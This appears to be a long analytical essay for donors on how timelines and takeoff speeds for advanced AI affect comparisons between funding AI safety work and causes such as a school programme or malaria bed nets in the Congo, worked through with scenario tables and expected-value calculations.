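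The strongest evidence for earlier dates came out in November 2026. METR, which tests AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a combined measure of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

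Lifland and colleagues estimated from these findings that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extended several trends, including researchers' reports of their own productivity and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated. Most of these simple projections put an SAR in the second half of 2027, and the slowest put it in mid-2028. If these projections are right, the short scenario should get most of the probability, and a donor has little reason to spend much on plans for the 2040s. Some work aimed at early dates would still be useful if AI arrives late. Forethought gives the example of safety research, which builds a community of researchers who can move on to other problems.

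Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then became more doubtful. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to let them run more experiments, and the extra computing power may explain some of the acceleration. He also questions staff reports of very large productivity gains. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its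 researchers rather than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The tasks AI completes reliably there are much shorter than the forecasts suggest, and the gap grew between June and October. This counts against projections that rely on tidy benchmark tasks, though it is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data.

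Even people who worry about AI takeover usually think the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

The November evidence is a good reason to move probability towards early dates, but not to drop the later ones. Suppose a donor changes the probabilities from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. AI safety's expected value rises from 28.8 to 56.4 units per dollar, and the programme's falls from 20.2 to 11.5. AI safety therefore goes from 1.43 times as good as the programme to 4.9 times. But the long scenario still supplies about 70% of the programme's value, so leaving it out would raise the ratio to about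 16.

### Combining forecasters who disagree

A donor who can't decide between two forecasters can mix their distributions by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they assign to each scenario. In the table below, one forecaster expects AI early, the other expects it late, and the donor gives them equal weight. The last column uses the earlier values for AI safety and the school programme.

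| | Short | Medium | Long | Median | AI safety ÷ programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 years | 11.1 |
| Late forecaster | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 25 years | 0.63 |
| Equal mixture | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 5 to 20 years | 2.7 |

Averaging the two medians gives 14 years, which is in the medium scenario. The mixture gives that scenario the lowest probability of the three, and neither forecaster considers it the most likely. A donor who planned for AI in 14 years would neglect both outcomes that the forecasters are worried about. Averaging the two ratios in the last column would also be a mistake, because it gives about 5.9 instead of 2.7.

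The August forecasts for an Automated Coder show the same problem with real numbers. Lifland and colleagues gave three dates each, by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived:

| Author | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

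The average of the three medians is December 2028, but it doesn't show the chance of an earlier or much later date, and a school programme would be worth far more in one case than in the other. Brendan Halstead gives a 10% chance that the milestone comes after January 2050, and Lifland gives more than that. Even if Kokotajlo gives such late dates no chance, weighting the three forecasts equally puts at least 7% after January 2050. It also puts at least 10% before July 2027.

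Mixing forecasts only works if they are for the same event under the same conditions. A donor can't mix Lifland's date for an Automated Coder with Ord's date for transformative AI without adding a delay to the first. Forecasters who share a model and data also provide less variety than the same number of independent forecasters. The three forecasters above all work with versions of one model, so a mixture of their views probably leaves out some of the ways that model could be wrong.

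### Why short timelines and fast takeoff go together

Forethought gives two reasons to think a fast takeoff, defined here as one lasting about a year or less, is more likely if AI arrives early.

AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. A company can test a software change quickly, while a new chip factory takes years to build. AI is also likely to automate the quicker kinds of improvement sooner. If AI research becomes fully automated in the next few years, software will probably drive the acceleration that follows. An acceleration that begins in the 2040s is more likely to depend on chip production, which would make it slower.

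The other reason is that both the date and the speed depend on how hard it is to make AI more capable. The more money, time and new ideas each improvement needs, the later AI will reach human level and the more slowly it will advance afterwards.

The same evidence can therefore change both estimates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as a strong reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner, and a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress then keeps accelerating. He describes a loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, this labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. The findings suggested that improvements in AI had provided much more labour than he expected. They showed less about whether extra labour can keep speeding up research when computing power grows at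 its usual rate.

A shortage of computing power could therefore break the link. AI might automate all of a company's research soon, but the automated researchers would still need to run experiments, and progress could level off at several times today's pace. Davidson also considers that some new methods might work only in very large training runs, so researchers would have to wait for more chips to discover or use them. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues' August update made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model because a company has to train a new system before it can benefit from most software improvements.

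Tadepalli describes another way to get an early date and a slow takeoff. An AI that is superhuman at AI research may still lack the data it needs to become superhuman at law, management or medicine. Collecting that data could take years however good the AI is at programming. METR studied progress in AI research, so its findings don't settle whether the remaining steps would be quick.

Long timelines could also be followed by a fast takeoff. If governments paused AI development for fifteen years but companies kept accumulating chips, AI could advance very quickly once the pause ended.

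### The joint table

Each scenario combines a timeline with a fast or slow takeoff. Its probability is the probability of the timeline multiplied by the probability of that takeoff speed on that timeline. The table uses a probability of fast takeoff of 0.75 for short timelines, 0.5 for medium timelines and 0.25 for long timelines. These numbers are illustrative, like the timeline probabilities.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of fast takeoff | Fast | Slow |
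|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Long | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The overall probability of a fast takeoff is 0.45. If timelines and takeoff were independent, the probability of an early arrival with a fast takeoff would be 0.45 times the 0.2 probability of short timelines, or 0.09. The correct figure is 0.15, two thirds higher. Assuming independence would also give 0.11 instead of 0.05 for an early arrival with a slow takeoff.

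This matters for any project that works only under some combinations of timeline and takeoff speed. Suppose a fund plans to use large numbers of human-level AI systems as safety researchers, and expects to have time to do this only if takeoff is slow. If the plan also depends on AI arriving within five years, assuming that timelines and takeoff speed are independent makes the plan look more than twice as valuable as it is.

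A donor who is only partly convinced by the link can use probabilities that are closer together, such as 0.6, 0.45 and 0.375. The overall chance of a fast takeoff is still 0.45, but the chance of an early, fast arrival falls to 0.12. Changing the timeline probabilities has a larger effect on that chance. With timeline probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the original chances of a fast takeoff, it rises to 0.375. If Davidson is right that the November findings also make an intelligence explosion more likely, a donor who shortened their timelines because of those findings should probably raise the 0.75 as well.

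## Estimating what AI safety work achieves in each scenario

The comparison with the school programme used illustrative values for AI safety work of 100, 20 and 2 units per dollar in the short, medium and long scenarios. To replace them, a donor has to estimate how much a dollar lowers the chance of disaster in each scenario, and how good the future would be if the disaster didn't happen.

In Forethought's note on short timelines, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill distinguish two kinds of work. One makes it less likely that AI systems will seize control from humanity, which is called an AI takeover. The other improves the future if no takeover happens, for instance by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

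Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover and V the value of a future without one, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The expected value of the future is P × V. Work that reduces takeover risk is worth the risk reduction times V, and work that improves a future without a takeover is worth the increase in V times P.

Suppose P is 0.8 and V is 0.25, so the future is worth 0.2. Raising P by 0.01 adds 0.0025, while raising V by 0.01 adds 0.008. A project that did both would add 0.0106, slightly more than the separate gains combined, because the better future also becomes a little more likely. A donor who considers only risk reduction can therefore misjudge leverage, since preventing a takeover achieves much less if a dictator then controls the world. The example doesn't show that V is easier to raise.

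### The case for more leverage if AI arrives early

If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, and the risk will probably be higher. Both are reasons to expect an extra researcher or dollar to achieve more.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the point about numbers into a formula. He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one more year is worth 100 times as much in the smaller field. The value of work aimed at an early arrival, relative to work aimed at a late one, is the product of three ratios:

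- how likely the early arrival is compared with the late one;
- how relevant today's work would be to the early problem compared with the late one, since people can see the near future more clearly;
- how much work the late problem will receive in total compared with the early one.

Cotton-Barratt counted an arrival in the next 20 years as early and one in the following 50 as late, and collected estimates from fellow researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates of the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, they make early-focused work about 3.3 times as valuable as late-focused work. Leverage leaves out the first ratio, so on these estimates it was 15 times as high for an early arrival as for a late one.

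A second version of the model allows today's work to attract more work later. A field that is 1% larger now stays 1% larger, and with logarithmic returns that extra 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was three times as much for the late problem, so leverage still favours an early arrival, but only by 3 to 1. That isn't enough to make up for the lower probability of an early arrival, since 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, and late-focused work comes out about 1.5 times as valuable as early-focused work.

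The estimates varied widely. In the first version, combining the lowest figure for each ratio gives 0.12, and the highest gives 153. The estimates are also more than ten years old, and their early window, which runs to 2035, now covers all of the short scenario and part of the medium one. The formula is less dated than the estimates, though Cotton-Barratt warns that a different assumption about diminishing returns could change the answer.

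*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) is a more recent version that starts from when people will make the most important decisions about AI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had put 15% of that importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. tlevin gives work a leverage of 3 in the first period, 1 in the next two and one third in the last. Multiplying each share by its leverage and rescaling to 100% produces weights of about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

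Somebody could start a policy job in 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree and then be 40% more effective each year. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of work at normal effectiveness equal five years at 1.4 times that. Spreading the important decisions over Greenblatt's periods puts the degree ahead, because so many of those decisions come late. Adding leverage weights reverses this and puts the immediate job ahead. But the leverage figures are adapted from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong.

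Safety work doesn't always achieve more when the risk is higher. An extra grant might change nothing if the risk of catastrophe is 99%, while a 20% risk leaves plenty to reduce. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will probably find most of the danger in scenarios where AI arrives unusually early, and should work on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect those scenarios to be hopeless and focus on later arrivals, where success is still possible. Delaney finds the reasons for acting on shorter timelines a bit stronger overall and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timelines, but acknowledges that the proper method is to weigh an action's impact across all of them.

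The same reasoning applies to the speed of takeoff. In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would make the danger obvious and could prompt perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Today's research would matter less in that case, so they think it should focus on fast takeoffs. A donor can account for this by averaging a grant's effect over takeoff speeds within each timeline scenario. If a grant reduces risk by 7 units in a fast takeoff and 3 in a slow one, and a fast takeoff has a 75% chance when timelines are short, the expected reduction in the short-timeline scenario is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6 units.

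### What more time adds

Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry more takeover risk, but argues that longer timelines give people who care about AI safety more time to gather money, train researchers and work out what to do. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would increase its resources two- to sixfold.

That growth helps a donor less if the rest of the field grows too. If a donor's fund and the whole field both double, the donor still provides the same share of the work, and under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns the donor's impact depends on that share. More time clearly raises leverage only if the donor's resources grow faster than everybody else's (which requires a separate estimate of future funding) or if better ways of using them appear. Forethought's example of a better use is a slower takeoff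 that could leave an extended period in which safety projects can hire thousands of human-level AI workers at once, without recruitment or training. However, governments and other funders will also have had longer to take up the best opportunities, and there may be less risk left to reduce.

Arrival in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027 would also allow another 8 to 18 years of progress in science, philosophy and institutional design, perhaps with help from AI. That progress could make each dollar of safety work more effective, but it could also help the rest of the world solve the problem without the donor.

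Forethought considers the reply about V the most neglected. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning of problems such as engineered pandemics and coups. However, a later arrival makes China more likely to lead AI development, which Taylor and MacAskill expect to lower the value of the future. It also lengthens the dangerous period before anyone has AI good enough to defend against the new threats. The value of preventing a takeover therefore needn't rise or fall steadily with the date AI arrives.

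### Forethought's rough calculation

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated V for three dates on which AI research might become fully automated. They assume that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that reaching one requires civilisation to avoid several failures in turn. Each probability below assumes no takeover and success in the rows above it. Taylor's estimate is listed first.

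| Requirement | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of a future without takeover | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

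Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. Taylor first estimates the chance that one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance and the United States 85%. If a country gains this advantage, she estimates the chance that power becomes extremely concentrated at about 50% for China and 22% for the United States. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. By 2035, she expects a coup in the United States to be less likely, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 30%. By 2045, China's chance is 50%, and the risk from a Chinese advantage alone is about 25%.

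The second row covers things like wars and engineered pandemics, and hardly varies. The third covers whether the people in power have values that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. MacAskill gives much lower figures for this row than Taylor, partly because he puts some weight on a narrow definition of good enough values. The last row covers people locking in their values too early, harmful ideas spreading, and groups with different values failing to reach a bargain that suits them all. The final probability is that a civilisation which passes every test then reaches a near-best future. The authors set it to 1 for all three dates because they had no strong view on how it changes.

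Multiplying the numbers in each column gives the bottom row, except for 2045. For that year, Taylor's percentages multiply to about 0.16, but she published 0.14, and MacAskill's multiply to 0.042, but he published 0.043. Neither difference changes how the dates rank by value.

Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrives in 2027 to have the same impact. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably achieve this larger reduction, so they should concentrate on early arrivals. Funders probably can't, because skilled people would be in short supply and few projects could make good use of tens of billions of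 dollars before the end of 2027. Forethought advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on dates nearer 2035.

For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, Forethought recommends focusing on scenarios where AI arrives more than ten years from now, such as in 2045. A takeover is probably easier to avoid if AI arrives late, so the improvement is more likely to matter. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 0.6 for an early arrival and 0.9 for a late one, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much if AI arrived late. Forethought doesn't know whether equally large improvements will be possible then. People concerned about safety will understand more, but they may have less influence over the companies or governments building the AI.

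Most of 2035's lead comes from the rows that are hardest to check. With only the first two rows, the lead would be 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for values and reflection guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. The authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made short timelines the most valuable. Before doing the calculation, they had expected longer timelines to be more valuable, and they hadn't fully appreciated how much China's chances would matter. They think the need to estimate V at all matters more than the values they found.

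Taylor and MacAskill would disagree about how much is at stake even if they agreed about the dates. Taylor's figure for 2035 is four times MacAskill's. This gap doesn't affect a choice between dates, but it changes the result fourfold when a donor compares preventing a takeover with buying bed nets.

### Multiplying within each scenario

A donor now has two uncertain quantities, the risk reduction and V, and needs the average of their product. Multiplying the two averages gives the wrong answer if the quantities move together. For any X and Y,

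E(XY) = E(X)E(Y) + Cov(X,Y).

The covariance, Cov(X,Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high in the same scenarios and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

Suppose a grant reduces takeover risk by 6, 3 and 1 units in the short, medium and long scenarios, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Taylor's values for 2027, 2035 and 2045 can approximate V in the three scenarios, although 2045 is at the end of the medium scenario and the long scenario covers everything after it.

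| Scenario | Probability | Risk reduction | V | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | 6 | 0.21 | 1.26 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Long | 0.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | | 2.8 | 0.206 | 0.632 |

The correct figure is 0.632. Multiplying the averages gives 2.8 × 0.206 = 0.577, which is about 9% too low. With MacAskill's values the error is only about 2%, because his V is just slightly higher in the short scenario than in the long one.

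Multiplying the averages can also give too high a figure. If V were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with later futures being better as the authors originally expected, the product of the averages would be 0.616. The correct figure would be only 0.48, because the grant reduces risk most in the scenario where avoiding a takeover is worth least.

With stronger correlations the mistake becomes serious. Suppose the size of the risk and the effect of an extra dollar on it are both 10 in the short scenario and 1 in the others. Each averages 2.8, so multiplying the averages gives 7.8. The correct answer is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8. (The averaged ratio in the school programme example was also 20.8, by coincidence, but there it was the mistaken figure.)

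None of these figures is a multiplier over another cause, because they compare one option with itself under different assumptions.

Published models often leave these links out. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model draws each uncertain input at random 150,000 times, independently of the others. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the missing correlations could reverse the model's rankings. Using three scenarios only partly solves this problem. It makes the most important link visible, because a donor has to say what every input would be if AI arrived early.

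### A grant usable now and a project that needs five years

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord discusses writing another book. He allows five years to plan, write and publish the book and for it to have an effect. He sees only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. He used to think he had no time for another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

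The 80% is right if the book would be equally valuable in every scenario. But a project that misses the short scenario may miss the one where it would have done the most good. In the grant example above, the short scenario supplies 0.252 of the 0.632, so a project with the same effects that came too late for that scenario would keep 0.38, or 60%. In the stronger example, where two factors of 10 coincide, it would keep only 4%. A slow project that would otherwise keep 80% of the value of one that is ready immediately must be 1.25 times as effective in the remaining scenarios to match it. The required multiple is about 1.7 if it would keep 60%, and 26 if it would keep 4%.

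Ord makes the same point less formally. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and he says that in some cases this matters more than the risk that a project will finish too late.

Slow projects can also have advantages. The table compares a research grant that a team can use immediately with a five-year project, such as founding a new research field. The grant funds research on today's AI systems, and that research becomes less relevant over time. The five-year project achieves nothing in the short scenario, but it trains people who can go on to train others. Each reduces risk by 2.8 units on average.

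| | Short | Medium | Long | Value with Taylor's V | Value with MacAskill's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant usable now | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.152 |
| Five-year project | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.600 | 0.160 |

The grant is 5% better on Taylor's figures, and the project is 6% better on MacAskill's. These differences are too small to choose between them, and a donor would do better to ask which team is more capable. Changing the timeline probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 matters much more, because it makes the grant about twice as good as the project on either set of figures.

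### Work that speeds up AI or does harm

The estimates so far assume that safety work lowers the risk or does nothing. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, describes how it could instead do more harm than good. Some of the reasons resemble the worries Yudkowsky and Dickens raised about weak research and faster AI development. Schmied adds that badly designed regulation could make things worse, campaigning could turn people against the cause, and raising awareness could speed up AI by drawing talented people into the field. According to Schmied, AI safety activity contributed to some extent to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

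Schmied gives about a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but would readily change that estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI safety, suspects that the odds of any such work doing good are worse than 51 to 49 when all indirect effects are included.

Odds like these reduce an estimate sharply. If a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 6 units and a 40% chance of raising it by 6, the expected reduction is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2 units, a fifth of what it would be if the grant were certain to help. With odds of 51 to 49, it would be only 2% of that amount. If the possible harm were larger than the possible benefit, the grant could increase the risk in expectation even if it were more likely to help. Schmied's 60% is a judgement about a whole field and doesn't cover the size of the effects, so a donor can't simply apply it to a particular project.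 Some projects, such as lobbying for a new law, have many more obvious ways to do harm than others.

The chance of harm may also depend on the timeline. Suppose the grant has a 60% chance of helping in the short scenario, where people are working in a hurry, and 90% in the others, and that the harm is as large as the benefit would have been. With Taylor's values, the grant is worth 0.354. Using the average chance of helping, 84%, for all three scenarios would give 0.430, about a fifth too much. Rethink Priorities describes a more extreme possibility, in which safety work is more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space. Its expected value could then become massively negative, because the failures would happen in the futures where the most people stood to lose.

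Speeding up AI has to be assessed differently because it changes the probabilities of the scenarios. The harm from this depends on how much the future is worth in each scenario, P × V, and not on leverage. Suppose P, the chance of avoiding a takeover, is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in the short, medium and long scenarios. With Taylor's values for V, the future is then worth 0.126, 0.216 and 0.126. On this scale, a grant that cuts takeover risk by one in a million in every scenario is worth 0.206 millionths. If the grant also moves probability from the medium scenario to the short one, it loses 0.09 millionths for each one-in-a-million shift. A shift of 2.3 in a million would cancel the benefit.

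The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that safety research contributes only a small part of total AI progress, and that other people would soon have made much of that part anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that the downsides of acceleration are much higher than they appear. Christiano may well be right that the share is small, but one project's effect on takeover risk is also tiny, so the donor has to compare that effect with how much the project speeds up AI.

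Acceleration isn't necessarily bad on these figures. Moving probability from the long scenario to the medium one gains 0.09 per unit, so a project that moved equal amounts from long to medium and from medium to short would break even. With MacAskill's values, the same project would do harm overall. In a related argument about takeoff speed, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that a researcher choosing a technical problem can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because early work matters most in that case. But somebody choosing a broad strategy can't, because the strategy may change how likely a fast takeoff is, and they would prefer a slow one.

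People also disagree about whether faster AI is harmful. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports acceleration largely because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. A donor who counts only those people should weigh getting these benefits sooner against any increase in the risk of a takeover. A donor who gives most weight to future generations has much less reason to care whether the benefits arrive a few years sooner.

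## Estimating what other causes achieve in each scenario

In the worked example, a school programme did 1, 10 and 40 units of good per dollar in the short, medium and long scenarios. Those numbers were illustrative, like the ones for AI safety, and a donor needs a proper estimate for whichever cause they are comparing with AI safety. Making that estimate would be a waste of effort if advanced AI left work on other causes nearly useless, as some people expect. Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined three arguments for that view and rejected all of them as general rules.

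### Three arguments that AI makes other work useless

The optimistic argument is that AI that does what people want will solve today's problems far better than people can. Mousa, a programme officer at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes a future in which AI makes many decades of biological progress in a few years and finds cures for a wide range of diseases. In that future, a charity that had spent those years developing a slightly better malaria drug would have achieved very little.

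Ending a disease takes more than inventing a treatment. Mousa points out that AI may speed up drug design much more than clinical trials, regulatory review or manufacturing, which would leave the problem of getting treatments approved and delivered to the world's poorest people. HIV drugs already work very well, but patients still lose access when governments cut the programmes that supply them. AI that does what people want might also make factory farms more profitable, since most people buy what those farms produce. If future AI will do today's work better than people can, that applies to safety research as well as malaria research.

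A 10% chance that AI kills everyone removes at most 10% of another programme's expected value, and less if some of the benefits come first. The pessimistic argument that nothing else matters unless people prevent this catastrophe is strongest for somebody who thinks it is both likely and close, because even a child saved today would then live only a few more years. Some bad outcomes leave people and animals alive, for instance under a permanent dictatorship or with far more factory farming. Work on political freedom or on attitudes to animals could matter more in those futures than it does now.

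Even someone who has no idea whether AI will go well or badly may expect it to make current plans obsolete. For example, a company that has promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens may not exist in ten years. On this argument, charities should save their money and make new plans once they can see what has changed.

Waiting has drawbacks, though. A field that stops work loses its experts, and some knowledge, such as whether chickens can suffer, will probably stay useful. Assuming that AI is as likely to help a project as to hinder it is a weak defence of current plans, because obsolescence usually pushes a project's value towards zero and nothing guarantees an equal chance of a gain. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, by the biologist ScienceMon (2025), argues that the same uncertainty is a reason to give to global health soon rather than wait, because by 2040 either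 nobody will be left to help or nobody will need much help.

Commenters on the Rethink Priorities analysis objected that AI work might still outweigh everything else. One suggested that AI might remove 50–90% of the value of other work, which would be enough to redirect a lot of money. A cause that keeps 30% of its value falls behind any alternative that was more than 30% as good and keeps its full value. The researchers accepted that AI can greatly reduce a project's value, but they refused to replace one general rule with a milder one because AI also makes some projects more valuable. Donors therefore have to estimate how much value each project would keep.

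### Adding up the years before AI

*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, a post addressed to people who fund global health and animal welfare, multiplies each year's benefit by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then. A fuller calculation adds whatever continues afterwards. Let bₜ be the benefit in year t, sₜ the chance that AI hasn't overtaken the programme by that year, and k the share of the benefit that survives once it has. The programme's value is the sum over all years of

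bₜ × [sₜ + k(1 − sₜ)].

Suppose a programme produces 1 unit a year for 20 years. AI arrives at the end of year 4 with probability 0.2, at the end of year 12 with probability 0.4, and after year 20 with probability 0.4.

| Years | Chance AI hasn't arrived | Value if nothing survives AI | Value if half survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5–12 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 13–20 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
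| Total | | 13.6 | 16.8 |

The programme still achieves 13.6 of its 20 units on average, even if AI wipes out all the benefits that would have come later. To compare it with AI safety, the donor should keep the scenarios separate, using values of 4, 12 and 20 if none of those later benefits survive, or 12, 16 and 20 if half do.

The programme keeps more of its value if AI arrives some time before its wider effects. If AI takes five years to affect the people the programme helps, they receive 9, 17 or 20 units, and the average rises from 13.6 to 16.6. This gain is almost as large as the gain from having half of the programme's benefits survive.

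A programme loses much more if its benefits come late. If the same 20 units come in years 11 to 30, and AI arrives after year 30 in the long scenario, the programme achieves nothing in the short scenario, 2 units in the medium one and 20 in the long one, an average of 8.8.

The post on spending decisions suggests that funders should shift some money towards projects that pay off quickly, such as pain relief. In one of its examples, the best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. The 20-year programme fits those proportions if the fast project produces 5 units in the first year and nothing later. If AI is certain to arrive at the end of year 4, the fast project does more good, because the programme produces only 4 units by then. With the probabilities above, the programme does more good, producing 13.6 units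 on average. For a donor who considers the medium and long scenarios equally likely, the fast project is better only if the short scenario is more than 90% likely.

### Bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it and GiveWell were giving the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million, the largest grant either had ever made. The money will buy about 92 million insecticide-treated nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and pay for some of their distribution between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that the grant would avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. GiveWell expects only about 46 million of the nets to be additional, because the Global Fund, an international health funder, would otherwise have bought some.

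The nets wear out quickly. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80% of children under one sleep under a net just after a campaign, about 50% do so two years later, and about 20% after three years. Suppose the foundation hands out a third of the nets in the middle of each year from 2027 to 2029, net use falls in straight lines between those figures, and protection stops after three years. If AI put an immediate end to malaria deaths, the share of the protection that children had already received would depend on the date:

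| Malaria deaths stop at the end of | Share of protection already received |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% |
| 2028 | 29% |
| 2029 | 59% |
| 2030 | 85% |
| 2031 | 97% |

If there is a 20% chance that deaths stop at the end of 2030, and no chance that they stop earlier, the grant keeps about 97% of its value (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85).

The first row may not apply even to someone who expects transformative AI in 2027, because AI is very unlikely to end malaria in the Congo immediately. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, a member of the Against Malaria Foundation's staff lists technologies that could affect the foundation's work, including vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread genetic changes through wild mosquitoes. All of them would take time to produce and deliver. If AI arrives at the end of 2027 and takes three years to end malaria deaths, 85% of the protection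 still comes before those deaths end. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cut off the protection without that delay.

Ordinary uncertainty about the grant matters more than AI on most timelines. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. GiveWell's own survey analysis, described in *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, found 16% lower mortality among children born in the year after a net campaign. The confidence interval includes a small increase in mortality, but the results for all the groups of children born after a campaign were jointly statistically significant. Trials in several other countries are also evidence that the nets work.

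### The later years of a saved life

A bed net prevents a death within a few years, but most of the value of preventing it comes later. A child who survives malaria at age two in 2029 might live for another 60 years, and most of that life could come after transformative AI.

If AI later eliminates malaria, the survival of a child saved by a bed net is no less valuable, because the child would have died before the cure existed. Hazem assumed that a donation keeps 10% of its value if AGI arrives and goes well. That assumption is easier to defend for money that a charity spends after AGI than for nets that children have already slept under.

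A catastrophe does take away the later years. Suppose the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in the short, medium and long scenarios, as in the earlier example about speeding up AI, and that a takeover kills everyone immediately. AI arrives 4, 12 or 30 years after the child is saved. In the short scenario the child can expect 4 years plus a 60% chance of the other 56, or 37.6 years. The medium and long scenarios give 50.4 and 57 years. The weighted average is 50.5 years, so the saved life keeps about 84% of its value.

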